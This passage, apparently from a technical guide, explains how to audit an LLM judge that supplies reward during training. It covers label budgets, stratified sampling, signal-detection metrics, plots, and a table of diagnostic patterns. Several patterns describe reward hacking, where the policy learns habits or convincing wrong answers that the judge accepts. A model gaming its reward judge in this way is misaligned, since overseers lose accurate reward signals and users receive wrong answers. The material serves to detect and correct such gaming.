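Crayton's planning figure for false-alarm rates between 20% and 30% is 292 wrong answers. When the policy is right 80% of the time, finding that many takes about 1,460 labels. The AUC figure assumes that the judge discriminates equally well on every prompt, so a real audit would need more.

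The worked example needs far fewer labels. With 50 correct and 50 wrong responses at each checkpoint, the standard error of a change in c is about 0.19, so a shift of 0.66 is easy to detect. The same hundred labels measure θ to within 0.10, which is enough to distinguish 0.50 from 0.89.

Stratified sampling somewhat reduces the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues grouped 8,000 of GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for simple random sampling. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most labels then went to groups with few answers. The stated confidences were badly calibrated, but this did no harm because they were used only to form the groups. A judge's verdict logit can also be used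 to form them.

A workable schedule is to label one response to each of 100 to 200 panel prompts at every checkpoint, and whole groups at the start, at the midpoint and whenever the smaller audit finds a problem. The exposure estimates from before training can help set the timing of the first audit. A sudden jump in reward or a change in response length is a good reason to run the next audit early, but neither is enough to establish what happened.

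### What to plot and what to do about it

The main plot shows θ with its interval beside the average reward. The plots below it show c and d′ with their intervals, the within-prompt AUC at the checkpoints that have whole groups, and the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, (1 − θ)F.

Another line can show, without new measurements, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of accuracy from the current reward and the previous audit's H and F. If this estimate is well above the measured θ, the gap multiplied by that audit's J is the amount of reward that came from easier acceptance.

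| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| θ rises; c, d′ and AUC hold | The answers are improving | Continue, and refit the calibration intercept to the new base rate |
| θ is flat; c falls; d′ and AUC hold | A habit raises right and wrong answers alike | Find the habit and remove it before judging, or subtract its offset |
| θ is flat or falling; d′ and AUC fall; accepted errors rise | Wrong answers have become more convincing | Stop, repair the judge, and resume from a checkpoint before the rise |
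| θ rises; d′ falls; accepted errors fall | Mostly the harder-to-spot errors remain | Continue, but test a stronger judge on what remains |
| d′ holds; within-prompt AUC falls | The judge recognises easy prompts but ranks their responses poorly | Give the judge a reference answer or replace it |
| θ rises; H falls; reward lags | Correct answers have taken a form that the judge rejects | Read the rejected correct answers and revise the judge's prompt |

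A falling d′ is ambiguous without the accepted-error rate. If a policy improves from 50% to 80% correct while F rises from 0.24 to 0.40, accepted errors fall from 12% to 8% of all responses, even though the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers. If accuracy instead reaches only 55% and F rises to 0.60, accepted errors grow to 27% of responses, and the policy is learning to produce errors that the judge accepts.

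The auditor should set the stopping thresholds before training begins. With 20 checkpoints and a 95% interval at each, one false alarm is expected even if nothing goes wrong, so the auditor should check a borderline result with a second sample before abandoning a run. Labels used to update the policy or repair the judge can't also be used to test whether those changes worked, so that test needs new prompts and new labels.
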